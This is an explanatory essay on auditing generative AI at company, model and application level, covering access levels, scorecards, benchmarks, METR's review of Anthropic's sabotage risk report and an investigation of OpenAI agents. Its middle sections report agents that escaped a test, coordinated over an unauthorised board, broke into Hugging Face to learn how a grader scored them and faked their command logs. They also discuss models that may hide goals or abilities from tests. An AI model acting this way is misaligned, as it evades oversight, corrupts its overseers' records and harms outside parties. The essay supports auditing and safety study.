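# Auditing generative AI at three levels: the company, the model and the application

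## AI auditing and its three targets

An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to those concerned. Accountants have long audited company books, and inspectors audit workplaces for safety. AI auditing applies this practice to software that learns from data. An auditor may check whether a system works reliably, whether it complies with the law, or whether its maker follows its own published principles. The academic field dates from 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*.

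Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code) makes it harder to decide what to audit, because one company trains a model and many others build products on it. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed that independent outsiders audit the company, the model and the products, and that each audit inform the others.

The case for auditing rests on three ideas. The first is that orderly and transparent procedure improves governance, which requires the company to keep records. The second is that looking for risks while designers are still at work catches some harms before anyone suffers them, which requires the auditor to start early. The third is that an auditor who is independent of the company will judge it more objectively, which requires the company to give an outsider access.

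*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between several terms that people often confuse. An evaluation measures some property of a model, a system or a company. Verification confirms one specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. Assessment covers both. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to provide assurance, which is the justified confidence that other people can place in the conclusion. For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues also require deep access to non-public information, a condition that Mökander and colleagues do not impose on every audit. Under that stricter definition, a researcher who tests a public chatbot from home is doing useful work but is not conducting an audit.

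### How a generative model reaches its users

Most AI audits before 2023 dealt with a specific application that had to meet known requirements. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim et al., 2021), for instance, presents a procedure for auditing software that helps employers hire. The auditor of a hiring tool knows who will use it, on whom and for what decision, and can look up the law that applies.

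A generative model goes through a longer training process before people use it. In pre-training, the provider (the company that trains the model and makes it available to others) feeds it an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the internet, and adjusts it until it predicts well how a passage continues. The examples don't need labels because the text itself contains the correct continuation. Further training uses much smaller sets of labelled examples and often human ratings, where people score the model's answers and the training procedure shifts the model towards answers that score well.

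The provider then either sells access to the model through an application programming interface (API) or publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. An API lets other companies' software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, while the weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Other firms add instructions, filters and tools, sometimes train the model further on their own data, and sell the result as an application. One model can be used in a medical product, a coding assistant and a translation service. Researchers call a model with this range of uses a foundation model.

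An audit designed for a hiring tool fails in several ways when applied to a generative AI model. Before anyone has adapted the model, the auditor has no definite purpose to check it against and no users to study. There is also no single set of rules to apply, because medical law differs from employment law and both differ between countries. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024), which extends the proposal from language models to generative AI at large, adds that the possible outputs are close to limitless, so nobody can guard against every bad one in advance. Larger models can also show abilities that their makers did not foresee. When someone is harmed, it is unclear how much responsibility lies with the model's provider and how much with the firm that built the application.

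### The three-level proposal

Both papers propose dividing the work among three kinds of audit. A governance audit covers the provider's procedures, responsibilities, incentives and risk management. A model audit covers the model's capabilities, limitations and training data. It takes place after initial training and before other firms adapt the model. An application audit covers one product's purpose, legality and effects on people, and it continues after launch.

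All three kinds of audit have precedents. IT auditors already examine whether a technology company develops software and manages quality adequately, which is most of what a governance audit involves. Computer scientists have long tested and verified models. Certifiers test consumer goods for safety and legal compliance before they go on sale, much as an application auditor would. Mökander and colleagues regard governance and application audits as established practice in software and systems engineering. Their main additions are a structured, independent audit of the model and the requirement that the three audits exchange results.

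The boundaries between the levels are partly a matter of convenience. How a provider collected its training data concerns company procedure, so it belongs in a governance audit, but the model auditor also needs to look at it because the model reflects the biases in that data. A fourth level could cover governance audits of the firms that build applications, but Mökander and colleagues leave it out because those firms are too many and too scattered.

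Other proposals divide AI auditing differently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also has model-level and governance-level audits, but its third kind covers the provider's systems around a model: protecting the weights, controlling who can use unreleased models, monitoring for abuse and responding to incidents. The three-level proposal doesn't assign these to any single level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware too, since an unannounced training run may matter more than any model on sale. Both schemes suggest that "the company" is a bigger target than the 2023 description of a governance audit conveys, though neither refutes the three levels.

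Auditing practice has been slow to follow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of leading developers still mostly tested model capability. They knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a developer's safety culture.

### Kinds of audit and the seven claims

Mökander and colleagues defend their design with seven claims derived from a review of earlier work on auditing. Most of the claims rest on distinctions that auditors already used. The claims are arguments about design, and the 2023 paper concedes that empirical research had not yet shown whether governance mechanisms of this kind work.

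In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a company or system with a fixed standard. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how it works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance auditing alone is unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models (Claim 1), because standards had yet to emerge and no sector's rules could fit a model with uses in every sector. They therefore placed risk auditing mainly at the company and model levels, and compliance auditing mainly at the application level, where specific laws apply. Their first reason has weakened now that California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are in place, though neither comes close to covering every use of a model. The second reason still holds. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead classifies audits by their criteria, as ethical, legal or technical,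 and allows one audit to combine them.

Internal auditors work for the company and usually report to its board. They can see nearly everything, but they may grow too close to the people they examine, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors avoid those problems but have trouble getting information. Claim 2 is that language models need external audits because fierce competition between providers and rapid technological change worsen the conflict of interest in internal audits. Neither paper settles which outsiders should do the work or who should pay them.

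Audits also differ in how the auditor works with the company. In an adversarial audit, an outsider tests a system without privileged access, usually to expose harm. In a collaborative audit, the company shares its records and expertise, and the aim is assurance. Claim 3 is that audits of language models require active collaboration. This is in tension with Claim 2, since a company that chooses what to share also partly decides what the auditor can find.

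In 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigation was external and collaborative, as Mökander and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI still controlled much of what the investigators could establish.

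Governance audits assess organisations, while technology audits assess systems. Claim 4 is that auditors need both. Claim 5 is that technology audits need substantial changes, because auditors developed them for systems with a defined function, such as software that reads X-rays.

Claim 6 follows from dividing technology audits more finely, into three types. Functionality audits examine what a system is for, model audits examine how it reaches its outputs, and impact audits examine what it does to people and the environment. For a neural network, a model audit covers its design, training data and test results. A newly trained model has no specific purpose and no users, so there is little for functionality and impact audits to assess. According to Claim 6, model audits therefore play a key part in warning application developers about a model's limitations.

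The remaining distinctions are about time. Auditors may work before deployment, when they may still prevent harm, or afterwards, when they can see real effects. Work after deployment may be continuous, or it may be a snapshot taken once or at intervals. Claim 7 is that effective auditing must include some continuous work after deployment. The 2023 paper bases this on models' unexpected abilities and on systems that keep learning in use, though it acknowledges that a model with fixed weights does not learn from new inputs. Brundage and colleagues give a stronger reason, which is that providers keep changing the software around a model even when its weights stay the same. They also report that outside assessments in January 2026 were still one-off snapshots with no known period of validity.

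The 2024 chapter by Mökander and colleagues keeps most of these distinctions but does not number the claims. It no longer treats collaboration as a general requirement, and says only that governance audits often work best with it. This weaker claim seems sensible because Claims 2 and 3 are hard to reconcile.

### Degrees of access

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the auditor can see. Four degrees of access matter here.

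| Degree of access | What the auditor can do | Audit that calls for it, in the three-level proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Application audit, sometimes with input data as well |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities, reasoning traces or part of the model's internal activity | None in particular |
| White-box | Inspect and modify the model's weights and internal activity | Model audit, with training data as well |
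| Organisational | Read internal records, interview staff and visit the premises | Governance audit, with technical details as well |

Token probabilities are the model's numerical estimates of which word or word fragment should come next. Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. The three "box" degrees of access build on one another. Organisational access is separate, since an auditor can have the weights without meeting any employees, or read every safety memo without having access to the model.

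The labels in the table follow machine-learning usage, which differs from that of the original proposal. Mökander and colleagues take their terms from an earlier version of the seven-level scale that Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards algorithm auditing*. At the lowest level, the auditor can observe only the development process, using checklists. Higher levels let the auditor query the model, then access the training inputs, the correct outcomes, the parameters and the learning objective. The top level, "white-box", covers everything the developer knows about the system. Mökander and colleagues extend this to facilities, documentation and personnel, so their use of the term includes access to the organisation as well as the system.

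In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "white-box access" as most machine-learning researchers do, to mean full access to the model: its weights, its internal activity and the ability to train it further. They class documents, code, data and the results of internal tests as "outside-the-box" access. Mökander and colleagues ask for white-box access in governance audits and only "medium" access in model audits, yet their model auditor can manipulate the parameters, which Casper and colleagues would call white-box access. Under the Casper definition, a provider that promised an auditor white-box access could hand over the weights without sharing any internal documents.

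The labels for lower levels of access are also used inconsistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow reasoning traces under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list them as grey-box. Koshiyama and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean querying a model with access to its training data and the correct outcomes. Readers of an audit report therefore learn rather little from the label alone. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their access and methods, which seems a minimum requirement.

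Charnock and colleagues also separate three things often grouped under the word "access": access to the model, information about it, and time. Time can be the most limited of these. They report that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goyal and colleagues add the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available for analysing the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

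### Is it enough to audit applications?

Someone could accept all of these definitions and still doubt that three levels are necessary, because harm happens to particular people using particular products. A model that gives poor medical answers is dangerous in a clinic but only a nuisance in a trivia game. On this view, it would be enough to audit the clinic's product, without auditing the model or its maker.

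The objection reflects a long tradition in safety engineering of assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this tradition and calls it downstream safety. Work on large general models is mostly upstream, meaning that it deals with properties that do not depend on any one product, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

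Mökander and colleagues reply that this is a false choice, because society can place checks at several points in a supply chain, and a provider remains responsible for reasonably foreseeable risks in the stages it controls. They agree that some risks, such as discrimination, are best judged in context, but argue that others are easier to address upstream. Their standard example is the sourcing of training data. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property* similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that blanket rules in either direction don't help.

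We can test the training-data example against a copyright case. A group of authors sued Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, for copying their books. The court's *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic assembled pirated and purchased copies into a central library, drew on it for training, and kept the copies permanently, even those it had decided not to train on. Yet according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached Claude's users. Fortune (2025) reported Judge William Alsup's holding that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for having taken it earlier. An auditor could have tested every product built on Claude without learning about the library, because finding it required asking the company where its books came from.

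The agents in the Hugging Face breach had escaped from a test, so an audit of customer products would not have covered them. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outsiders. They add that improvements upstream are efficient, because each one benefits every application that uses the model.

The objection therefore fails as a claim about where risks lie. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, makes a version that is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what auditors can do. He accepts the three levels in principle, but few rules can force a provider to undergo a deep audit, and a business that rents a model through an API cannot realistically demand one. He borrows the "zero trust" principle from computer security, under which organisations assume no component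 is trustworthy and verify continuously wherever they have real control. For most organisations, that means their own application, where they know the users and can keep logs, and where local law and institutions can respond when something goes wrong.

The copyright case gives him some support, because the account of Anthropic's library comes from a court order, and nothing in it suggests that an outside auditor could have got the same information by asking. However, his own method starts with automated black-box tests of the underlying model before turning to the application. For a hospital or a bank, this is probably the best plan available today, but it leaves the buyer taking the provider's conduct on trust. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model or system too.

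## Governance audits of the company that builds the model

In a governance audit, the auditor studies how a provider makes decisions about its models, for example who approves a release and what happens when an employee reports a problem. Mökander and colleagues give the auditor at least three tasks, which are to review the company's governance structures, create an audit trail of how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. They say little about what evidence the auditor needs for each task, but ordinary auditing practice provides much of that guidance.

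### Reviewing governance structures

The auditor checks whether the provider develops models according to good practice, and whether its quality management (the routines a company uses to check its own work) can detect risks specific to generative AI. Large providers already employ people to do this, but Mökander and colleagues also want an outside auditor because of confirmation bias, since the people who run a process tend to notice the evidence that it works.

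An auditor would ask for the company's risk policy, the minutes of meetings where managers approved or delayed a release, and the log of incidents and near misses. The auditor would also review the rules for pay and promotion, since a bonus for launching on time can undermine a careful policy. Interviews show whether employees' descriptions of the process match the documents. Mökander and colleagues advise auditors to keep accountability separate from blame at this stage, presumably because employees who fear punishment will not volunteer near misses.

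A sound finding follows one risk from start to finish, showing, for example, that a tester reported a problem, a committee considered it before the launch, and the company either fixed it or recorded why it accepted the risk. The auditor should record a failure if the committee met only after managers had announced the launch date, or if reports of problems stopped with someone who had no power to act. An empty incident log is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was looking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so its log for those days would probably have shown no incidents.

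### Creating an audit trail

An audit trail is a set of dated records from which an outsider can reconstruct how the provider built a model. Mökander and colleagues want it to cover the model's intended purpose, the design choices, and the procedures for training and testing. Companies already produce some suitable documents. A model card summarises what a model is for and how it performed in tests, a datasheet records where a dataset came from and what it contains, and a system card describes a whole AI system, including the parts around the model. Mökander and colleagues single out Meta's detailed notes on its OPT language model as an example to follow.

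They give two reasons for the effort. A provider that states a model's purpose in advance can more easily enforce a licence that allows only certain uses. And people who must justify a design choice in writing have to face its trade-offs, which should lead to more careful ethical thinking. The second benefit is less certain, because a company can decide first and write the justification later.

Published cards are summaries, so the auditor also needs the underlying records: training logs, version histories, records of where data came from, and raw test results, including those from tests the company abandoned. The auditor can then trace a number in the system card to the test that produced it, the model version tested, and the person who approved publication. The audit trail has failed if the auditor can't complete this trace, or if the file history shows that someone wrote the design rationale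 after the release.

The phrase "creating an audit trail" leaves unclear who should create it. An auditor who writes the company's records will later be judging their own work. It seems better for the auditor to specify what the records must contain and for the company to keep them.

### Mapping responsibilities

Since a provider remains responsible for reasonably foreseeable harm, the auditor needs to know who inside the company carries that responsibility. Mökander and colleagues give the example of *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found it less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved the software after the study was published. Mökander and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology could do better and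 that the main cause was poor risk management. If so, someone at each company should have caught the problem earlier, and the auditor could use a map of responsibilities to identify that person.

The auditor can map who is responsible for what from organisation charts, job descriptions, release approvals and contracts with the firms that build on the model. Charts tend to make responsibilities look clearer than they are, so it helps to test the map with a scenario. The auditor might ask several employees, separately, who would take charge if a chatbot began revealing personal data. In a well-run company they name the same person, and that person has the authority and staff to act. The company fails the test if each team names another team, or if the head of safety is responsible for preventing harmful releases but cannot delay one.

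The map of responsibilities also has to cover customers. A contract may assign all responsibility for harmful outputs to the application developer, even though only the provider can inspect or retrain the model. An auditor should report that as a gap, even if both parties agreed to it.

### Access and reports

All three tasks require access to the organisation. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that nondisclosure and data-sharing agreements will slow the work, but consider them necessary because the auditor must examine safeguards on high-risk projects that a provider may not want to discuss in public. They point out that IT auditors routinely see everything about a client's operations and performance. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by, for example, letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

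Providers are beginning to give outsiders access on these terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of work inside the company. It described this as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

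The auditor then reports to three audiences. Directors and senior managers receive a full account of weaknesses in the company's governance, often with recommendations, though the company remains responsible for acting on them. Regulators receive a report that helps them check compliance with specific laws, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that providers register high-risk systems in a central database. Application developers need to know what the model is for, how the provider tested it, and what its known risks and limits are.

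Mökander and colleagues say that governance audits improve accountability because companies have to publish the results, which makes cover-ups harder. They also say that the full report usually stays private, which is in some tension with the first claim. The public benefit therefore depends on how much the shorter, published versions include. Brundage and colleagues accept summaries or redacted reports for the public, provided that boards, executives and sometimes regulators see everything. They would also give the company a formal chance to correct factual errors but prevent it from influencing the conclusions.

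### Which risks a governance audit can reach

Mökander and colleagues judge what each audit covers using a list of six risk areas that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021. The areas are discrimination, information hazards (leaks of private or sensitive information), misinformation, malicious use, harms from interacting with humanlike systems, and automation and environmental harms.

A governance audit directly addresses two of these. It reduces malicious use because the auditor reviews the provider's rules on who may use a model and under what conditions. It also reduces information leaks. Attackers can sometimes extract sensitive training data from a finished model, and the auditor reviews how the provider gathered that data and trained the model. For discrimination, misinformation and harmful interaction, Mökander and colleagues expect only an indirect benefit from greater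 transparency, and rely mainly on model and application audits. They do not say which audit should deal with environmental harm. The governance auditor seems best placed to do so, since the provider holds the records of how much computing power and electricity it used.

The list is outdated because it has no entry for an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes, a remote concern for most companies in 2021. Brundage and colleagues do include this risk under unintended system behaviour, which they list alongside misuse, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour has since become the main subject of outside reviews at the leading developers.

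### The AstraZeneca case

Before Mökander turned to language models, he and Luciano Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent a governance audit of its AI against ethical principles. They published the study as *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

Earlier research on governance audits focused on metrics and ways of displaying results, but the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were ones familiar to large organisations: applying the same standards across units that largely managed themselves, deciding what the audit should cover, explaining the changes to staff, and measuring whether anything had improved. On this evidence, a company should expect its own employees to do much of the work, some of it before the auditor arrives.

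AstraZeneca is only one case, and inspections are routine in its industry. A young AI company with fewer records and a faster release schedule might find it harder to prepare for an audit.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, completed its first review of this kind in October 2025. It reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger from Anthropic's own models as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. METR had seen the unredacted drafts, and Anthropic published METR's review (METR, 2025) and an internal review together with the report.

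METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the successor report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the process in more detail. Anthropic defines sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government. METR's task was to judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound. It was narrower than a full governance audit and did not include mapping responsibilities inside the company.

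Anthropic shared the draft on 11 February 2026, METR returned comments two weeks later, and Anthropic revised it by 3 March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. The two sides communicated through a shared chat channel and comments on the document, and METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points.

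METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Anthropic had tested the model for harmful goals in artificial scenarios, and METR thought the model might have recognised these as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from such an assessment.

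METR's other main objection was to how Anthropic had established the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a survey of its staff, in which none of 16 respondents believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR noted from Anthropic's system card that five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and could not tell how much because Anthropic had not described it in detail. A governance auditor should look for changes like these, since a reader who saw only the final figure would think the staff had been unanimous from the start.

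Private access had a limited effect on the review. METR found that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and the survey problem was visible in a public document. The correspondence mostly helped Anthropic, whose answers led METR to drop or downgrade several criticisms. In one case, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks, and said that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

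METR could also vouch for the cuts, which readers of the public version could not do. It judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

How much assurance this gives depends partly on who controlled what was published. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reports that it only had to reword one minor point. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them. METR also says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, so some of the assurance came from experience with the model.

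METR has since reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing several companies together makes it easier to see which weaknesses they share.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how an automated test would score their work.

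OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

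Since OpenAI had selected the transcripts, the investigators needed to know whether any were missing. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and checked whether the agent that wrote each one was in their dataset. They estimated that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Financial auditors do something similar when they pick delivery notes at random and check that each sale appears in the accounts. This check works only if the two sets of records are reasonably independent, and here OpenAI supplied both.

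The agents had also interfered with the audit trail by faking the output of some of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out more convincing forgeries. A governance auditor at an AI company now has to consider whether the AI systems, as well as employees, have altered the records.

Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI provided free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model's analysis also tended to reflect the point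 of view of whichever agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

Another reason for doubt was that about 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves been running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. Fortune (2026) quoted Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The investigators still say they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

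*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives some idea of how much such analysis can be trusted. Several models searched for misbehaviour in agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When false alarms were allowed on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities.

At those error rates, most alarms would be false when misbehaviour is rare. If an agent hid its abilities in ten of 10,000 transcripts, an AI reviewer would find eight of them and raise about 500 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where an auditor must catch almost every case. By the same reasoning, the broad patterns in the Hugging Face report are probably more reliable than its accounts of what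 individual agents did, some of which the investigators could not fully verify by hand.

The scope is the greater limitation for a governance auditor, because the investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's management. They learned a great deal about the company's agents, but the agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

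A separate exercise came closer to testing the company's own controls. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They had access to OpenAI's code and staff, and they found several new weaknesses.

### Scorecards based on public documents

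Other organisations grade AI companies from outside. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices, mostly from public information.

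The people who compile a scorecard can check whether a company has published a safety policy, what the policy covers, and whether the company has weakened the wording since the previous year. They don't need permission, and they can apply the same questions to every company, including those that would never admit an auditor. Auditors can also use the results to decide where to start. If a company discloses nothing about its training data, for example, they know to ask about it. But a transparency score measures only disclosure, so a company that fully described a poor safety process could score higher than one that said nothing about a good process.

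Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely include exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. More disclosure would only partly solve this, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential and outsiders may lack the expertise to interpret what is disclosed.

Anthropic's report described a scan of the model's training environments to check whether any of them rewarded the model for seeking power. Someone scoring the report could have marked the scan as done. In the Anthropic review, METR asked about the scan and learned that it had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that Anthropic had then done a basic human review of those. The gap turned out to be minor, but only someone who could question the company could have found that out.

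A written policy is evidence of what managers intended, but an auditor has to look at particular decisions to find out whether employees follow it. Suppose a policy requires the safety team to approve every model before release. The auditor could choose several releases at random, compare each approval date with the launch date, and ask the people who signed what they had read beforehand. The auditor needs access inside the company to do this, since public documents are not enough. The company must also hand over a complete list of its releases, including models that only its own employees use.

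## Model audits of capabilities, flaws and training data

A provider uses a model audit to decide what to fix and which uses its licence should forbid. Firms that build applications use it to learn what the model does badly before they rely on it. Mökander and colleagues expect similar tests to serve both purposes, with a different report for each audience. Auditors largely have to choose those tests themselves, because no standard yet defines a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026).

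### Assessing a model without a fixed use

An auditor can assess a model by examining properties that don't depend on how it is used. For example, the auditor can check the training data for gaps or inconsistencies without knowing whether the model will be used in a hospital or a bank. This is expensive and technically difficult when the dataset is very large.

The other way is to test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. The auditor sets it tasks from fields such as medicine, law and programming, links each result to a characteristic such as robustness, and weights the results to get an overall score. Mökander and colleagues think this approach may work better for judging performance, although the auditor still has to decide which uses to include.

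A weighted overall score can hide a decline in one skill. The company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, and the version introduced in October gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on this index but three points lower on a separate coding index. The coding score fell mainly because the model lost 14 points on one test, where it left out key facts more often. A software firm that looked only at the overall score would have expected an improvement. Auditors should therefore publish the separate results so that readers can apply their own weights.

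Mökander and colleagues give three criteria for choosing which characteristics of a model to test. A characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning it is linked to a specific risk. It should transfer predictably to applications built on the model. And auditors should be able to measure it with the tools they have. A tendency to reproduce private training data meets all three, since it threatens privacy, applications can inherit it, and a metric for it exists. A model's parameters are easy to count, but their number fails the first criterion because it doesn't correspond to any particular harm.

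The 2023 paper applies these criteria to four characteristics: performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. It presents them as examples to which auditors will add others. The 2024 chapter leaves out truthfulness, which it describes elsewhere as hard to define in a way that works everywhere.

### Performance and the ageing of tests

Auditors measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often compare the model's score with that of people. The 2023 paper's main example was GLUE, which combined several language tasks into one number. Models had quickly reached the level of non-expert humans on GLUE, so it did little to distinguish between them. Researchers had already moved on to the harder SuperGLUE and BIG-bench, which are now outdated too.

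Their successors have become outdated even faster. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-checked questions, intended as the last academic test of its kind. When it was published in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. That model used tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but the test has clearly lost much of its power to separate the best models. In October, Artificial Analysis had already replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 immediately scored 68%.

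Benchmarks also lose value when their questions leak into training data, because a model can then recall an answer without working it out. Keeping the questions secret helps, and 60% of the new Intelligence Index is based on private questions or withheld answers. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

A tester can reduce this problem by publishing only some of the questions and comparing scores on the public and private ones. Artificial Analysis did this across 86 models for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated and differed by only 0.2 points on average, with the public questions slightly harder. Models that had memorised the public questions would have done better on them, so this is good evidence that leaks had not distorted the results.

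A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. In a test called GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only if they meet every criterion that experts set for the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. Under this rule, a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 12 criteria would pass only 28% of the time, so Astra's score does not mean that two-thirds of what it wrote was wrong. The strict rule suits work in which one error ruins the document, while a score for each criterion would suit a first draft that someone will correct.

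METR rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, instead of giving a percentage score. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This scale has no ceiling at 100%, but evaluators have to keep building longer tasks to use it, and someone still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time.

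### Robustness

Robustness is how well a model copes with unexpected inputs. A model that isn't robust may work poorly for people whose writing differs from its training data, or attackers may find wording that defeats its safeguards. To measure robustness, an auditor takes tasks that the model can do, changes the inputs and records how far the score falls. AdvGLUE, the example given in both papers by Mökander and colleagues, does this by making adversarial changes to language tasks.

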